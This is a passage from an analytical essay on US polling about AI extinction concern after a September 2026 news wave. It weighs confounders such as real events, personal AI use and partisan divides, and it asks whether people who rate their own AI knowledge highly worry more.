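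None of the extinction results above comes from a question asked both shortly before and shortly after 8 September. Concern about extinction may well have jumped that month, but these polls can't show by how much. They also can't show whether any jump lasted, because that would require asking the question again over the following months. The precedent of 2023 suggests that it might not have, since concern about extinction was 10 points lower by the end of 2024.

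The same applies to the priority voters give AI. The Argument's figure of 6% dates from before the attack on Hugging Face and the calls for a slowdown, either of which could have led voters to rank AI higher. Quinnipiac's finding that 91% consider guardrails for AI important doesn't show that they did, because respondents didn't have to choose between guardrails and other things they wanted from the government.

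### What else changed

Suppose a pollster had asked the right question on 1 September and again on 22 September, and concern had risen by 12 points. The rise would not measure the effect of the coverage alone, because the news reported real events. Three rival chief executives had asked for a slowdown, and a person who read their posts on X and never opened a newspaper also had a new reason to worry. Critics of the press mostly claim that the manner of the coverage adds alarm that the facts don't justify, and a national average can't separate the effect of the manner from the effect of the facts.

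People's own experience of AI was also changing. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and that 27% use AI every day. Someone who sees a chatbot do in a minute what used to take them an afternoon may become more worried about AI even without reading news about it.

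Politicians' statements are another possible cause, given the gap between liberals and conservatives. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, which runs studies on how people reason, found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. But in YouGov's September 2026 poll, 53% of Democrats considered AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. President Trump had called the extinction warnings a hoax a few days earlier, but he can't have created the whole divide that week. In February and March, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans had told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race.

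This divide also suggests that the volume of coverage does not by itself determine concern. Allaham and colleagues found that existential risk took up a slightly larger share of stories about AI harms in right-leaning outlets than in left-leaning ones. If the amount of such coverage determined concern, conservatives should have become at least as worried as liberals. This is only weak evidence, because the article counts end in 2024 and many conservatives get their news elsewhere. A proper comparison of coverage with opinion would first require counting the articles published since then.

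Public worry about AI can be a cause of news coverage as well as an effect of it. Editors know that readers are worried and may commission more stories for that reason.

Polling the same people repeatedly would help separate the effect of following the news from the effect of events themselves. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) questioned about 1,300 Americans on AI in February and March and largely the same people in June and July, which provides a baseline from before the September wave. If researchers polled such a group again and knew how much news each person followed, they could compare changes in opinion. For example, concern might rise from 45% to 57% among people who follow the news closely and from 40% to 48% among people who avoid it. Because both groups lived through the same events, the 8-point rise among the avoiders would be a rough estimate of the change without much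 direct exposure to news. At most, the remaining 4 points could tentatively be attributed to following the news.

Even the 4 points might have another explanation, since people who follow the news closely differ from other people in education, age and politics, and may react more strongly to the same event. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments avoid that problem, but they can't measure how much of the national change came from headlines.

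### Do people who know more worry more?

In the YouGov poll of late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents, according to MarketingProfs. This seems to support Hashim's view that people dismiss the danger because they don't understand the technology.

But people can misjudge how much they know. Someone who has watched 50 hours of videos about superintelligence might sincerely claim to know a great deal and be unable to explain how a language model is trained, while an engineer who is aware of everything she hasn't read might claim to know only a little. Interest in a subject also makes people think they know more about it, and worried people have a reason to be interested. Worry could therefore lead people to claim knowledge, rather than the other way round.

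Self-ratings of knowledge could be misleading. In an invented example, 100 people say they know a great deal about AI, but only 40 of them pass a test on it. If 14 of those who pass and 35 of the 60 who fail are concerned about extinction, the group as a whole matches the 49% in the poll. But only 35% of those who pass are concerned, about the same as in the general public, so the whole difference would come from people who overrate their knowledge.

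Using AI isn't a test of knowledge either, and its relationship with worry depends on what people are asked. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never did. Age could explain part of this difference, because 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over, and young people were probably more likely to be using chatbots then. But users were more optimistic than non-users about AI's effects on society. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected a positive effect and 27% expected a negative one. In March 2026, YouGov reported that 62% of people who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects.

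These results could both be true, since a person who finds the software impressive may expect it to do a lot of good and also take more seriously the idea that a later system could be dangerous. The link between use and fear of extinction may have changed since April 2023, because frequent users then were early adopters of a product a few months old, and most adults have since tried this kind of software.

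Gallup found that the share of Americans who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, and that attitudes soured in the second of those years. The results don't show that the people who learned more were the ones whose attitudes soured, and respondents were again rating their own knowledge.

Sabus and colleagues gave British journalists a quiz, and those who scored higher weren't significantly less likely to see AI as a threat, but the question was only about the threat to journalism. A similar quiz in a national poll about extinction would show whether the people in the 49% understand AI or only think they do. It would need questions about both how the systems work and the arguments over catastrophe, because a person can know a lot about one and almost nothing about the other.
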